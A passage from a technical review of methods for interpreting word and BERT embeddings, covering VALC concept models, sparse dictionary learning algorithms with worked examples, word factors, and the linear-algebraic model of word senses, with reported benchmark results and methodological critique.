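N(eⱼ; μₖ, Sₖ) is the density of embedding eⱼ under concept k. E[log θₖ] is the expected logarithm of the concept's weight in the document, and equals Ψ(γₖ) − Ψ(Σᵢ γᵢ), where Ψ is the derivative of the log-gamma function. Setting the derivative with respect to φⱼₖ to zero, with the probabilities of each word summing to one, gives

φⱼₖ ∝ exp(E[log θₖ]) · N(eⱼ; μₖ, Sₖ)^wⱼ.

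The same procedure for the document's parameters gives γₖ = αₖ + Σⱼ φⱼₖ. For the concept's mean, it gives a weighted average over all the words in all the documents:

μₖ = Σ φⱼₖ wⱼ eⱼ / Σ φⱼₖ wⱼ.

The covariance is the corresponding weighted average of the products (eⱼ − μₖ)(eⱼ − μₖ)ᵀ. The program alternates between updating φ and γ for the documents and updating the means and covariances of the concepts.

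Wang and colleagues give different updates for φ and γ. In their update for φ, the density has no exponent and wⱼ multiplies the whole expression. Because wⱼ is the same for every concept, it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The weights instead enter through γₖ = αₖ + Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼₖ and through the means and covariances, whose formulas are the same in both versions.

For example, suppose a word's log density is 2 higher under a politics concept than under a government concept, and the document uses both equally. With the printed update, politics has probability 0.88 regardless of the attention weight w. With the update derived above, it has probability 0.73 if w = 0.5 and 0.98 if w = 2, so more attention makes the word's concept assignment more certain.

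Wang and colleagues state a bound that applies wⱼ only to the log density. The printed updates follow from a slightly different bound, in which wⱼ multiplies everything that word j contributes, as if the word occurred wⱼ times.

They also prove that the bound can't exceed the mutual information between the embeddings and the concepts minus a constant, and conclude that VALC finds the optimal concepts. That conclusion is too strong, because raising the bound only raises the minimum that the mutual information can be, and a model with a lower bound could still have more mutual information.

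### VALC's editing experiments

The main test is whether removing a concept from BERT's representation of a document corrects a classifier's prediction. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's summary vectors without changing BERT, and fitted 100 concepts to each of three datasets. These were 20 Newsgroups (16,309 documents), BBC News (2,225 articles in five categories) and M10 (8,355 texts from ten academic fields, averaging 5.9 words).

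To edit a vector e, VALC first approximates it as a weighted average of the concept means:

minimise ‖Σₖ xₖμₖ − e‖², with every xₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ xₖ = 1.

It then subtracts ω xₖ μₖ for one concept k, where ω sets the strength of the edit. The baselines use other edits. BERTopic and CETopic delete the input words that belong to one cluster. SHAP and LIME, two methods that score how much each input contributes to a prediction, replace one coordinate of the summary vector with its average over a batch of documents. The resulting test accuracies, in per cent, were:

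| Method | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 51.26 | 69.74 | 93.72 |
| SHAP or LIME | 61.74 | 75.60 | 95.96 |
| BERTopic | 60.76 | 76.79 | 95.52 |
| CETopic | 61.93 | 79.18 | 96.86 |
| VALC, random concept | 51.13 | 69.76 | 93.72 |
| VALC, ω = 1 | 54.63 | 73.56 | 95.52 |
| VALC, best ω | 62.54 | 80.74 | 96.41 |
| BERT trained along with the classifier | 64.38 | 82.54 | 97.76 |

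VALC has the highest accuracy of the editing methods on two datasets. On BBC News, CETopic leads by one article in a test set of about 223.

These gains don't mean that VALC improves classification, because the published algorithm uses each document's true label to choose the edit. It tries removing each concept and selects the removal that gives the classifier the lowest loss on that label. The control with random concepts doesn't isolate the effect of choosing concepts this way, because it also makes a much smaller edit, subtracting only one hundredth of a concept mean.

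The result for SHAP and LIME casts more doubt on accuracy gain as a measure of interpretability, because an edit can evidently raise accuracy without involving a readable concept. Editing a single coordinate of BERT's vector raised accuracy on 20 Newsgroups by 10.48 points, compared with 11.28 for VALC, although single coordinates generally have no clear meaning.

Wang and colleagues got a more modest result in a test that didn't use the true label to edit anything. Adding each document's concept mixture θ to the classifier's inputs raised accuracy by 0.48 points on 20 Newsgroups, 1.02 on M10 and 1.18 on BBC News.

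They also measured faithfulness by training a logistic regression to make predictions from each method's explanations. VALC scored 89.8% on 20 Newsgroups, 99.5% on M10 and 100% on BBC News, compared with 79.2%, 96.4% and 100% for CETopic. The targets were presumably BERT's own predictions, since even the fully trained BERT classified only 64.38% of the 20 Newsgroups documents correctly. If so, the concept mixtures retain most of the information that determines BERT's output.

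Evidence that people can interpret the concepts is limited to examples. A concept that Wang and colleagues label "data analysis" has "sampling" and "similarity" among its top words. Others are harder to name, such as one labelled "farming" with the words "term", "summer" and "heating". When BERT classified a document on petroleum chemistry as agriculture, Wang and colleagues attributed the mistake to the word "air", which belonged to the farming concept. They didn't test this explanation by removing the word, or ask independent judges to label the concepts.

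### LDA topics compared with a network's predictions

Oved, Feder and Reichart (2019), in *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*, used LDA to interpret a network but did not fit the LDA model to the network's vectors. They trained networks to predict from a basketball player's pre-game interview whether he would be above or below his recent average on each of seven measures, such as points and personal fouls. Their best text-only network, built on BERT, was right in 57.5% to 63.4% of cases, depending on the measure, compared with 50.4% to 58.9% for always predicting the most common outcome.

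Oved and colleagues then fitted 36 LDA topics to the words of the interviews and looked for the topic most associated with the network's positive predictions. For personal fouls, its top words included "aggressive", "defensively" and "guard". For points, they included "fun", "star" and "enjoy". The topics for the two measures of shot distance seemed unrelated to the task.

For six of the seven measures, the network's average confidence in a positive prediction rose steadily with the topic's share of the interview. The method produces part of this pattern, because Oved and colleagues chose each topic for its association with positive predictions on the same test interviews.

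The approach works for any text classifier because it needs only the texts and the predictions. Oved and colleagues also correlated all 36 topics with the predictions of a second network, an LSTM, and found weaker correlations than for BERT. But a correlation can't show that a network uses a topic, because players who talk about aggressive defence may also use other words that the network relies on. VALC does model the vectors inside the network, but it too would need an intervention to show which concepts affect a prediction.

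### One topic for each vector

Gaussian LDA and VALC are both mixtures over vectors, so each token's embedding has one topic, and the models treat any difference between the embedding and that topic's mean as noise.

Suppose the finance topic is centred at (2, 0), the river topic is centred at (0, 2), and the static vector for "bank" is (1, 1). In a document that uses both topics equally, each has probability 0.5, and choosing either one leaves an error as long as the vector itself. The model cannot add half of each mean, which would reproduce the vector exactly.

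Contextual embeddings reduce this problem for word senses, because each occurrence of "bank" has its own vector. But each vector may still represent several things, such as the word's sense, its grammatical role and the tone of the sentence, and the model must account for all of them with one concept.

VALC's probabilities φ only represent uncertainty about which concept a vector came from, and in a space with many dimensions that uncertainty can almost disappear. Suppose two spherical Gaussians with variance one have means that differ by 0.3 in each of BERT's 768 coordinates. A vector at one of the means has a log density 34.6 higher under its own Gaussian than under the other, which gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to one.

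The models therefore decompose a document into topics but do not decompose individual embeddings. Lda2vec adds topic vectors together, but only to build the document's vector, and it does not decompose the word vectors. VALC's editing step comes closer, since it approximates an embedding by a weighted average of concept means. But it does this only after fitting, and VALC chose those means as the centres of groups of embeddings, not for how well they combine. Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model makes such a sum part of the model, and dictionary learning chooses its atoms so that a few of them add up to each vector.

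## How a sparse dictionary is fitted to word vectors

The atoms and the codes depend on each other, so it is hard to find both at once. Most methods start with a rough dictionary and alternate between finding the codes with the atoms fixed and improving the atoms with the codes fixed. In the first step, each embedding's code is a separate problem, and the second step is a least-squares problem. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calls these the sparse encoding step and the dictionary update step.

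### Sparse encoding by greedy search

The encoding step holds the dictionary D fixed and searches for the code x that reconstructs an embedding y from at most k atoms with the least error. This problem is NP-hard, as Valentin and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Matching pursuit builds the code one atom at a time. It keeps a residual r, the part of y that the code doesn't yet explain, which at the start is y itself. In each round, it takes the inner product of r with every atom and picks the atom dⱼ whose inner product is largest in absolute value. It adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual:

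r ← r − (r · dⱼ) dⱼ.

Suppose the atoms are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is y = (2.2, 1.6), which equals 1 × d₁ + 2 × d₃. With k = 2, matching pursuit proceeds as follows:

1. The inner products of y with the atoms are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. The program picks d₃ with a coefficient of 2.6, which leaves a residual of (0.64, −0.48).
2. The inner products of the residual with the atoms are 0.64, −0.48 and 0. The program picks d₁ with a coefficient of 0.64, which leaves a residual of (0, −0.48).

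The program has found the right atoms but the wrong coefficients, leaving an error of length 0.48. Because d₁ and d₃ have an inner product of 0.6, the first round's coefficient of 2.6 includes 0.6 that comes from d₁. A third round would remove the remaining error by adding d₂ with a coefficient of −0.48, but the code would then use three atoms for a vector that two atoms can represent exactly.

Orthogonal matching pursuit picks atoms in the same way, but after each pick it refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares. In the example, it also picks d₃ and then d₁. It then solves

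x₁ + 0.6x₃ = 2.2 and 0.6x₁ + x₃ = 2.6,

which gives x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 2 exactly. The refit leaves a residual at right angles to every chosen atom, hence the method's name. It also takes more computation, and Valentin and colleagues used plain matching pursuit because it is faster.

### When a solver finds the right atoms

An exact fit doesn't prove that a solver has found the atoms that generated the vector. In two dimensions, any two atoms that aren't parallel can reproduce any vector. If y were (1, 1), made from d₁ and d₂, orthogonal matching pursuit would pick d₃ first because its inner product with y, 1.4, is the largest. It would end with 0.25 × d₁ + 1.25 × d₃, which equals y but uses d₃ in place of d₂.

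The risk depends on the dictionary's mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Valentin and colleagues cite a theorem that if k atoms generated y without noise, orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the code whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The three-atom dictionary has μ = 0.8, so the theorem covers only k = 1. It can cover larger k in higher-dimensional spaces. For 3,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, a general lower bound on coherence gives μ ≥ 0.055, so even the best possible dictionary has a guarantee for at most nine atoms per vector. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a solver can succeed well beyond it, as it does for the vector (2.2, 1.6).

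### Sparse encoding with an L1 penalty

The other common approach swaps the limit k for the penalty on absolute coefficients, known as the L1 penalty:

minimise ½‖y − Dx‖² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|.

With the dictionary fixed, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The penalty also sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Its slope is λ even for a tiny coefficient, so the best coefficient for an atom is zero if adding a small amount of that atom reduces the error at a rate below λ. A penalty on squared coefficients has almost no slope near zero, so it would leave many tiny nonzero values.

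The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats two operations. It first takes a gradient step that reduces the error and then shrinks every coefficient towards zero:

v = x + Dᵀ(y − Dx) / L,

xⱼ = sign(vⱼ) · max(|vⱼ| − λ/L, 0).

L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, and dividing by it keeps the steps small enough for the algorithm to converge. The second line is the soft threshold, which sets any value within λ/L of zero to zero and moves all others closer to zero by λ/L.

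In the three-atom example L is 2, so with λ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.1. Starting from zero, the first gradient step gives (1.1, 0.8, 1.3), and subtracting the threshold gives the code (1.0, 0.7, 1.2). The next code is (1.14, 0.57, 1.22). All three atoms are still active, but the coefficient of d₂ keeps shrinking and reaches zero at the 31st step. The code settles at (0.875, 0, 1.875).

The penalty selects d₁ and d₃ because they reproduce y with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. That sum is 3, compared with 3.8 for d₁ and d₂ and 5 for d₂ and d₃. But the penalty also makes both coefficients 0.125 too small. A least-squares refit on the chosen atoms would restore them to 1 and 2.

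FISTA, the fast version of ISTA, adds momentum by taking each gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. With the standard momentum schedule, the coefficient of d₂ reaches zero at step 13 instead of step 31. After t steps, the upper bound on the gap between the current and optimal objective values shrinks in proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA. Replacing the soft threshold with max(vⱼ − λ/L, 0) makes either algorithm produce non-negative codes.

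### Updating the dictionary

K-SVD, the classic algorithm that Valentin and colleagues adapted, improves one atom at a time. To update atom j, it takes only the embeddings whose codes use that atom and removes the contributions of all the other atoms from them. What remains is a matrix Rⱼ that atom j alone should explain:

Rⱼ = Y − Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ, summing over all atoms except j,

where Y holds only those embeddings and xᵢ is the row of their coefficients for atom i. The best new atom and coefficients are the ones whose product dⱼxⱼ is closest to Rⱼ. The singular value decomposition supplies them directly. The new atom is the first left singular vector of Rⱼ, and the new coefficients are the first right singular vector times the largest singular value.

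For example, suppose two embeddings use the atom (1, 0), and subtracting the other atoms' contributions leaves residuals of (2, 1) and (1, 2). The atom can fit only the first coordinate of each residual, so the squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The matrix with these residuals as columns has singular values of 3 and 1, and its first singular vector is (0.71, 0.71). The update replaces the atom with this vector and sets both coefficients to 2.12, which reduces the squared error to 1.

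Leaving out the embeddings that don't use the atom keeps their coefficients at zero, so the codes stay sparse. The update can't increase the total error, because the old atom and coefficients were among the candidates. Greedy encoding can increase it, because a new search may return a worse code than the old one.

The alternative is to move all the atoms a little by gradient descent. For a single embedding with residual r, each atom moves by

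dⱼ ← dⱼ + η xⱼ r,

where η is the step size. Atoms with large coefficients move furthest towards the unexplained part, and atoms that the code doesn't use stay put. After two rounds of matching pursuit on (2.2, 1.6), for example, d₃ has a coefficient of 2.6 and the residual is (0, −0.48). A step with η = 0.1 moves d₃ from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.6, 0.68), and the program then rescales it to length one.

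Each gradient update to the dictionary needs only a small batch of embeddings. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) encoded each batch of 100 word vectors with about 500 steps of FISTA, then updated the dictionary once. In this update, they scaled the step for each parameter by an estimate of the objective's curvature. The 200,000 updates took two to three hours on one graphics processor.

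### Signed sparse codes for existing word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied the L1 approach to finished word vectors. They minimised

Σᵢ (‖yᵢ − Dxᵢ‖² + λ‖xᵢ‖₁) + τ‖D‖²,

where ‖xᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients in the code of word i. The last term keeps the atoms short. Without it, the program could avoid the L1 penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. They trained the atoms and codes together with a form of gradient descent that averages each coefficient's gradient over time and sets the coefficient to zero when the average is no larger than λ.

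They used four sets of published vectors: word2vec, GloVe, the Global Context vectors, which come from a network that also uses the whole document, and a set built from parallel texts in several languages. They chose λ and the number of atoms by performance on WordSim-353, and required at least 90% of the coefficients to be zero. The table gives the average score over seven other tasks. Six are classification tasks scored by accuracy. The seventh, SimLex-999, is scored by correlation with human similarity ratings, with the correlation expressed on a 100-point scale.

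| Input vectors | Dimensions | Atoms | Non-zero coefficients per word, approximately | Average score, original vectors | Average score, sparse codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| word2vec | 300 | 3,000 | 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Global Context | 50 | 500 | 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 |

The codes scored 4.2 points higher on average and improved every classification result. They did less well on similarity, where the SimLex-999 score fell from 43.6 to 41.7 for word2vec and from 28.7 to 28.1 for the multilingual vectors. The shorter vectors, which started from lower scores, gained the most.

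"Sparse" is a relative term here. A GloVe code with 270 non-zero coefficients has almost as many numbers as the original vector, and far more than the maximum of nine that the coherence theorem can cover. The average of about ten for the Global Context vectors seems inconsistent with an example from Faruqui and colleagues, in which three animal words share 102 active atoms. If the average is right, those words must be very unusual.

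In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) reran the method with 1,000 atoms on the 17,000 most frequent words. Accuracy again improved on question classification (identifying whether a question asks for a person, a place or some other type of answer), from 82.8% to 89.2% with GloVe and from 88.4% to 91.8% with word2vec. But it fell on noun-phrase bracketing (deciding whether a phrase such as "blood pressure medicine" groups its first two words or its last two), from 73.1% to 70.3% with GloVe and from 78.1% to 72.2% with word2vec. Faruqui and colleagues had reported gains of 4.4 and 1.5 points on that task. The rerun used fewer atoms and a different choice of classifiers, and either could explain the difference.

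The improvements probably come from the codes making the information in the original vectors easier for a simple classifier to use. The codes can't add information about words, because the program computes them from those vectors. Faruqui and colleagues used logistic regression, which can only add up weighted inputs. An atom's coefficient is a non-linear function of the word vector, since it stays at zero until the atom is useful enough to overcome the penalty. The classifier can therefore give weight to a group of words that no single direction in the original space separates from the rest.

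Their other experiments fit this explanation. Accuracy with GloVe rose as they increased the number of atoms from 300 to 3,000, and the benefit shrank with still larger dictionaries. They also tried two simpler methods that made the vectors sparse without adding dimensions. Replacing the coordinates with ones and zeros lowered the average score from 71.0 to 69.0, and using ones, zeros and minus ones lowered it to 69.8, while the learned codes raised it to 75.2.

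### Why non-negative codes are easier to read

A signed code is harder to interpret because a negative coefficient subtracts an atom. In the three-atom example, 1 × d₁ + 2 × d₃ simply lists how much of each atom to add. Three rounds of matching pursuit give 0.64 × d₁ − 0.48 × d₂ + 2.6 × d₃, which reproduces the same vector by adding too much of d₃ and cancelling the excess with d₂. A reader might wrongly conclude from this code that the word is related to d₂.

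When coefficients can be negative, the words with large positive coefficients on an atom may share one clear theme and the words with large negative coefficients may share another, so a reader must interpret both lists and decide whether the themes are really opposites. With non-negative codes, each atom has one list of top words, and a coefficient of zero means that the atom is absent.

Subramanian and colleagues add a psychological argument. People describe a thing by naming a few properties it has and seldom mention those it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

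Requiring codes to be non-negative increases the number of atoms needed. Signed codes can represent every point of a 300-dimensional space with 300 atoms, while non-negative codes need at least 301 and, in practice, a separate atom for each of two opposite meanings. With only d₁, d₂ and d₃, no non-negative code can reproduce (−1, 0), and the best one is all zeros.

In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell combined sparsity with non-negativity in a method called non-negative sparse embedding. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the method factorised a table of word co-occurrences. Its sparse codes were therefore the word embeddings themselves, not a decomposition of another model's vectors.

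Faruqui and colleagues required non-negative codes only for a second version of their vectors, in which they then replaced every non-zero coefficient with one. These binary codes scored 0.6 points higher on average than the signed ones, although they did worse with GloVe. For classification, which atoms a word uses seems to matter more than how much of each it uses. Finding the best binary code directly would be another NP-hard problem, with about 100 million unknowns for a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 1,000 atoms.

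### Word factors

Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes of the coefficients and required only that they be non-negative:

minimise ½‖Y − DX‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₁, with X ≥ 0 and every atom of length at most one.

They argued that words differ in the number and strength of their components, so neither binary codes nor a fixed number of components per word (k) would suit them. With λ = 0.5, they learned 1,000 atoms, which they called word factors, from 300-dimensional vectors. They trained on words sampled in proportion to their frequency, so the factors fit common words best.

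To name a factor, they looked at the words with the largest coefficients for it, weighted by frequency. They found a "medical" factor with words such as "hospital" and "nurse", and a "superlative" factor with "strongest", "funniest" and "largest". They couldn't identify a meaning for somewhat under 10% of the factors. Some of these were active at a low level on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others seemed to consist of rare words regardless of meaning.

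In GloVe vectors trained on web pages, the main factors of "apple" are "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". The vector is thus a sum with separate terms for the company and the fruit, plus two for other aspects of the fruit. "China" has factors for countries and Chinese places, but also one for pottery, because training ignored capitalization. Some factors are grammatical. The vector for "won" combines factors for matches, awards and sports with one for the past tense.

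The factors can also show differences between models. "King" had a "bedding" factor in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, presumably because of king-size mattresses, but not in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues found that "king" occurred in Wikipedia with the words of the "royal" factor more than 30 times as often as with those of the "bedding" factor. In fastText, which builds a word's vector from its letter sequences, "sing" had an unusually large coefficient for the "present tense" factor, which they traced to the letters "ing".

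Zhang and colleagues also used the factors to solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". The standard method returns the word nearest to woman − man + king. Its wrong answers are often close in meaning but have the wrong form, such as "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". To filter out such errors, Zhang and colleagues first grouped factors that tend to be active on the same words, since several factors often share a meaning. For each type of analogy, they then accepted a candidate only if its activation on the relevant group was higher than that of the words on the other side of the relation. In the example above, "queen" must have a higher activation on the "female" group than the male words in the test.

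| Word vectors | Accuracy, standard method | Accuracy with factor groups |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, skip-gram | 72.70% | 76.63% |
| word2vec, continuous bag of words | 72.56% | 75.59% |
| fastText | 74.42% | 75.86% |
| GloVe | 72.69% | 77.96% |

The improvement was larger for grammatical analogies than for those about meaning (7.2 points versus 2.5 for GloVe). But the comparison with the standard method is uneven. The standard method uses only the three words in each question, while the filter also uses other words from the same set of questions and requires knowing which group of factors represents the relation. The gains are evidence that the factors track relations such as gender and verb tense, but they don't show that the factors would help with an analogy of unknown type.

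### Dictionaries made of words

Templeton avoided the problem of naming atoms by choosing them from the word vectors. The dictionary stays fixed, so the program has no dictionary update step. Templeton started with the 30,000 most frequent words in a set of fastText vectors. Removing capitalised words and everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives left about 11,000 candidates. A greedy procedure chose 3,000 of them, favouring words that were similar to many others but not to those already chosen.

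Eleven further atoms represent grammar. The noun atom, for example, starts as the average vector of all nouns, and the past-tense atom as the average difference between about 50 pairs of present and past forms. Templeton made these eleven directions perpendicular to one another and removed their components from the 3,000 word atoms. To encode a word, the program measures how far its vector extends along each grammatical direction, subtracts those parts, and uses FISTA to encode the rest.

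The result is an equation in ordinary words. "Carbon" is 0.79 × "nitrogen" + 0.30 × "fossil" + 0.13 × "wood" plus 17 other terms, including the 11 for grammar. Coefficients can be negative, and some terms make little sense. "Churchill" begins with 0.84 × "wartime" and includes 0.36 × "statesman", but also −0.14 × "astronomer". Labels can also mislead. The words with the largest coefficients for the atom labelled "shall" were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so the atom seems to represent a formal tone more than the verb itself.

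Fixing the atoms increased the reconstruction error only slightly compared with a learned dictionary at the same sparsity.

### The cost of sparsity

Templeton tested both the sparse codes and the dense vectors reconstructed from them, which separates two causes of worse performance. If the reconstructions do worse than the original vectors, the encoding has lost information. Any further drop from the reconstructions to the codes must come from the change of format. The sentiment task used IMDB film reviews. Templeton writes the L1 penalty λ as α.

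| Vectors | Average non-zero entries | Analogies | Sentiment | Question classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, original | 300 | 88% | 85.35% | 84.2% |
| Codes by the method of Faruqui and colleagues | 136 | 65% | 85.54% | 84.4% |
| Templeton, α = 0.1, codes | 127 | 50% | 87.51% | 86.2% |
| Same, reconstructed | 300 | 83% | 85.08% | 81.4% |
| Templeton, α = 0.35, codes | 20 | 20% | 86.46% | 84.0% |
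| Same, reconstructed | 300 | 33% | 83.00% | 75.8% |

With 127 non-zero entries per code, the reconstructed vectors still solve 83% of analogies, so encoding loses little of the information needed to solve them. With 20 entries, most of that information is lost. Using the codes directly instead of the reconstructions causes a separate loss, from 83% to 50% at the weaker penalty. Analogy tests compare vectors by cosine, and the cosine between two codes does not reflect how close the directions of different atoms are. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.8, but if each is an atom and is encoded using only itself, the cosine between their codes is zero.

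Zhang and colleagues didn't face this problem because they still searched for the nearest word among the original vectors and used the factors only to reject candidates.

In classification, the format has the opposite effect. The reconstructions scored below the original vectors on both tasks, but the codes always scored above the reconstructions, and at α = 0.1 they also scored above the original vectors. This supports the view that a linear classifier benefits from the form of a sparse code, sometimes enough to make up for the lost information. The lead on question classification is small, though, since two percentage points amount to ten questions in the standard 500-question test set.

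Readability can also conflict with accuracy in choosing the number of components. When Subramanian and colleagues increased the number in a sparse autoencoder for word vectors from 1,000 to 2,000 or more, the components became more coherent, but performance on the tasks dropped severely. Reducing the number to 500 made the components less coherent. In the extreme case, a dictionary has one atom for every word in the vocabulary. Each code then has a single non-zero coefficient, the reconstruction is perfect and every atom has an obvious name, but the codes contain no information about which words are alike.

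## Word senses as a weighted sum, and the discourse atoms that recover them

Zhang and colleagues found separate factors for the company and the fruit in the vector for "apple". It isn't obvious why a word's vector would contain its senses as a sum, because word2vec and GloVe fit nonlinear functions of co-occurrence counts and their objectives don't refer to senses. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) derived the sum from a simple model of text and then used dictionary learning to look for its terms.

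Their claim rests on a thought experiment. Suppose someone labelled every "tie" in a corpus as tie₁ for the garment, tie₂ for the drawn match and so on, and trained a vector for each label. The ordinary vector for "tie" should then satisfy

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + …,

with non-negative weights α. Arora and colleagues call this the linearity assertion.

### The Gaussian walk model

In their model, a hidden vector c, the discourse vector, represents what a passage is about. For each window of n words, the model draws c from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S. It then draws each word independently with probability

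p(w | c) = exp(c · v(w)) / Z(c),

where Z(c), the partition function, is the sum of exp(c · v(u)) over all words u in the vocabulary. In an earlier version, c had length one and moved slowly over a sphere as the text went on, hence the "walk" in the name. The derivation below treats each window separately.

The model also needs the assumption that Z(c) ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²) for some constant Z, which means the partition function depends on the length of c but not its direction. This is plausible if the word vectors point fairly evenly in all directions. If they followed a spherical Gaussian distribution with variance s² along each axis, the average of exp(c · v) would be exp(s²‖c‖²/2), which has the assumed form when s² = 2.

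The assumption makes the exponent quadratic in c, so c still has a Gaussian distribution after we observe some words. For a single word w, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | w) ∝ exp(c · v(w) − cᵀ(½S⁻¹ + I)c),

which has mean (S⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v(w). For a whole window, the mean is (S⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of the window's word vectors. Averaging the second mean over all windows that contain w must give the first. Setting the two equal and solving for v(w) gives Theorem 1:

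v(w) ≈ A · (average word vector in the windows containing w), with A = n(S⁻¹ + 2I)(S⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

The matrix A is the same for every word. It multiplies the average by (n + 2nλ)/(1 + 2nλ) along an axis on which c has variance λ. With n = 10, the factor is 5.5 for λ = 0.05 and 1.09 for λ = 5, so A gives less weight to the directions in which discourse varies most. Arora and colleagues found that the direction their fitted matrix shrank most was close to the vectors for "with", "as" and "the".

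Theorem 2 is the linearity assertion with specific weights. If two senses s₁ and s₂ occur f₁ and f₂ times, then

v(w) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v(s₁) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v(s₂).

The proof splits the windows containing w by sense. The average over all these windows is a weighted average of the averages for s₁ and s₂, with each sense weighted by its share of the windows. The linear map in Theorem 1 turns each sense's average into that sense's vector. Because linear maps preserve weighted averages, the vector for w is the same weighted average of the sense vectors. If the garment sense of "tie" is at (4, 0), the match sense is at (0, 4), and 75% of occurrences refer to the garment, then "tie" is at (3, 1).

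According to the model, word2vec and GloVe vectors differ from v(w) only by another linear map, so the theorem applies to them too.

### Testing the theorems

To test Theorem 1, Arora and colleagues sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia and averaged the vectors in a 20-word window around each occurrence of a word. They weighted the average by smooth inverse frequency (SIF), which multiplies each vector by a/(a + p(w)), where p(w) is the word's share of the corpus and a is a small constant. With a = 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of the corpus has a weight of 0.02, and one that makes up 0.001% has a weight of 0.99.

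They fitted A to two thirds of the words by least squares and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix. Since the test words played no part in the fit, this shows that a single linear map connects words to their contexts. It doesn't confirm the rest of the model, because other models could imply the same relation.

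The matrix A also explains why older methods, which find a word's senses by clustering its contexts, can produce cluster centres close to common function words. When Arora and colleagues grouped 1,000 contexts of "access" into five clusters, the words nearest to one cluster's centre were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they multiplied the centre by A, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

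They tested Theorem 2 with pseudowords, replacing both words of each randomly chosen pair with one new token throughout the corpus. They then trained a vector for each token while keeping the vectors of unaffected words fixed. The true "sense" vectors are the original vectors of the two words. The table compares the trained vectors with the sums that the theorem predicts, for GloVe and for squared-norm (SN) vectors, a similar type based on the earlier version of the model. The error is the squared length of the difference between the trained and predicted vectors, divided by the squared length of the prediction.

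| | 10 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, cosine | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| GloVe, error | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SN, cosine | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SN, error | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

With 30,000 pairs, pseudowords replace about 90% of the vocabulary. Most of a pseudoword's neighbours are then also pseudowords, so the original vectors are no longer a good standard.

Even the high cosines are weak evidence for the weights. Word frequencies vary widely, so one word in a random pair is often much more common than the other. If the common word is ten times as frequent, and the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the predicted sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the common word's vector alone. A pseudoword vector with no contribution from the rarer word would therefore still have a high cosine with the prediction. The errors are also larger than they may look,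 since a squared error of 0.29 means the difference is about half as long as the prediction.

To test real senses, Arora and colleagues turned each WordNet sense into a vector by applying SIF and then A to its definition and example sentences. They then measured the cosine between each word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors. It averaged 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for skip-gram and 0.76 for SN, whereas a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the space spanned by three others. But the test allows any linear combination of the sense vectors, so it can't show that the weights are positive or match the senses' frequencies.

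### Do the weights match frequencies?

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, came closer to the original thought experiment by using Wikipedia links as sense labels. A link's target shows whether "apple" refers to the company or the fruit. They sorted the targets into 34 classes, such as food, organization and person. On a corpus of 550 million tokens, they trained an ordinary skip-gram vector for each linked noun and a separate vector for each of its classes. They then summed each noun's class vectors, once weighted by frequency as in Theorem 2 and once with every weight set to one.

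A classifier had to identify a noun's classes from a single vector. With 300-dimensional vectors and a small neural network as the classifier, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.752 for the frequency-weighted sums, 0.787 for the ordinary vectors and 0.832 for the equally weighted sums. Ordinary vectors therefore seem to give rare senses more weight than Theorem 2 predicts, but less than an equal share. This evidence is indirect because Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared the classifier's performance on the vectors, not the vectors themselves.

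*On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) reports that the squared length of a sense's vector reflects how frequent the sense is, particularly for common words. If the same is true of the class vectors, even the equally weighted sum favours frequent senses.

Rare senses are hard to recover. The classifier's recall on ordinary vectors dropped sharply for classes that accounted for less than 30% of a noun's occurrences. A method that decomposes the finished vectors faces the same limit, because a rare sense contributes too little to the vector to stand out from the noise.

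### Shared words in transformers

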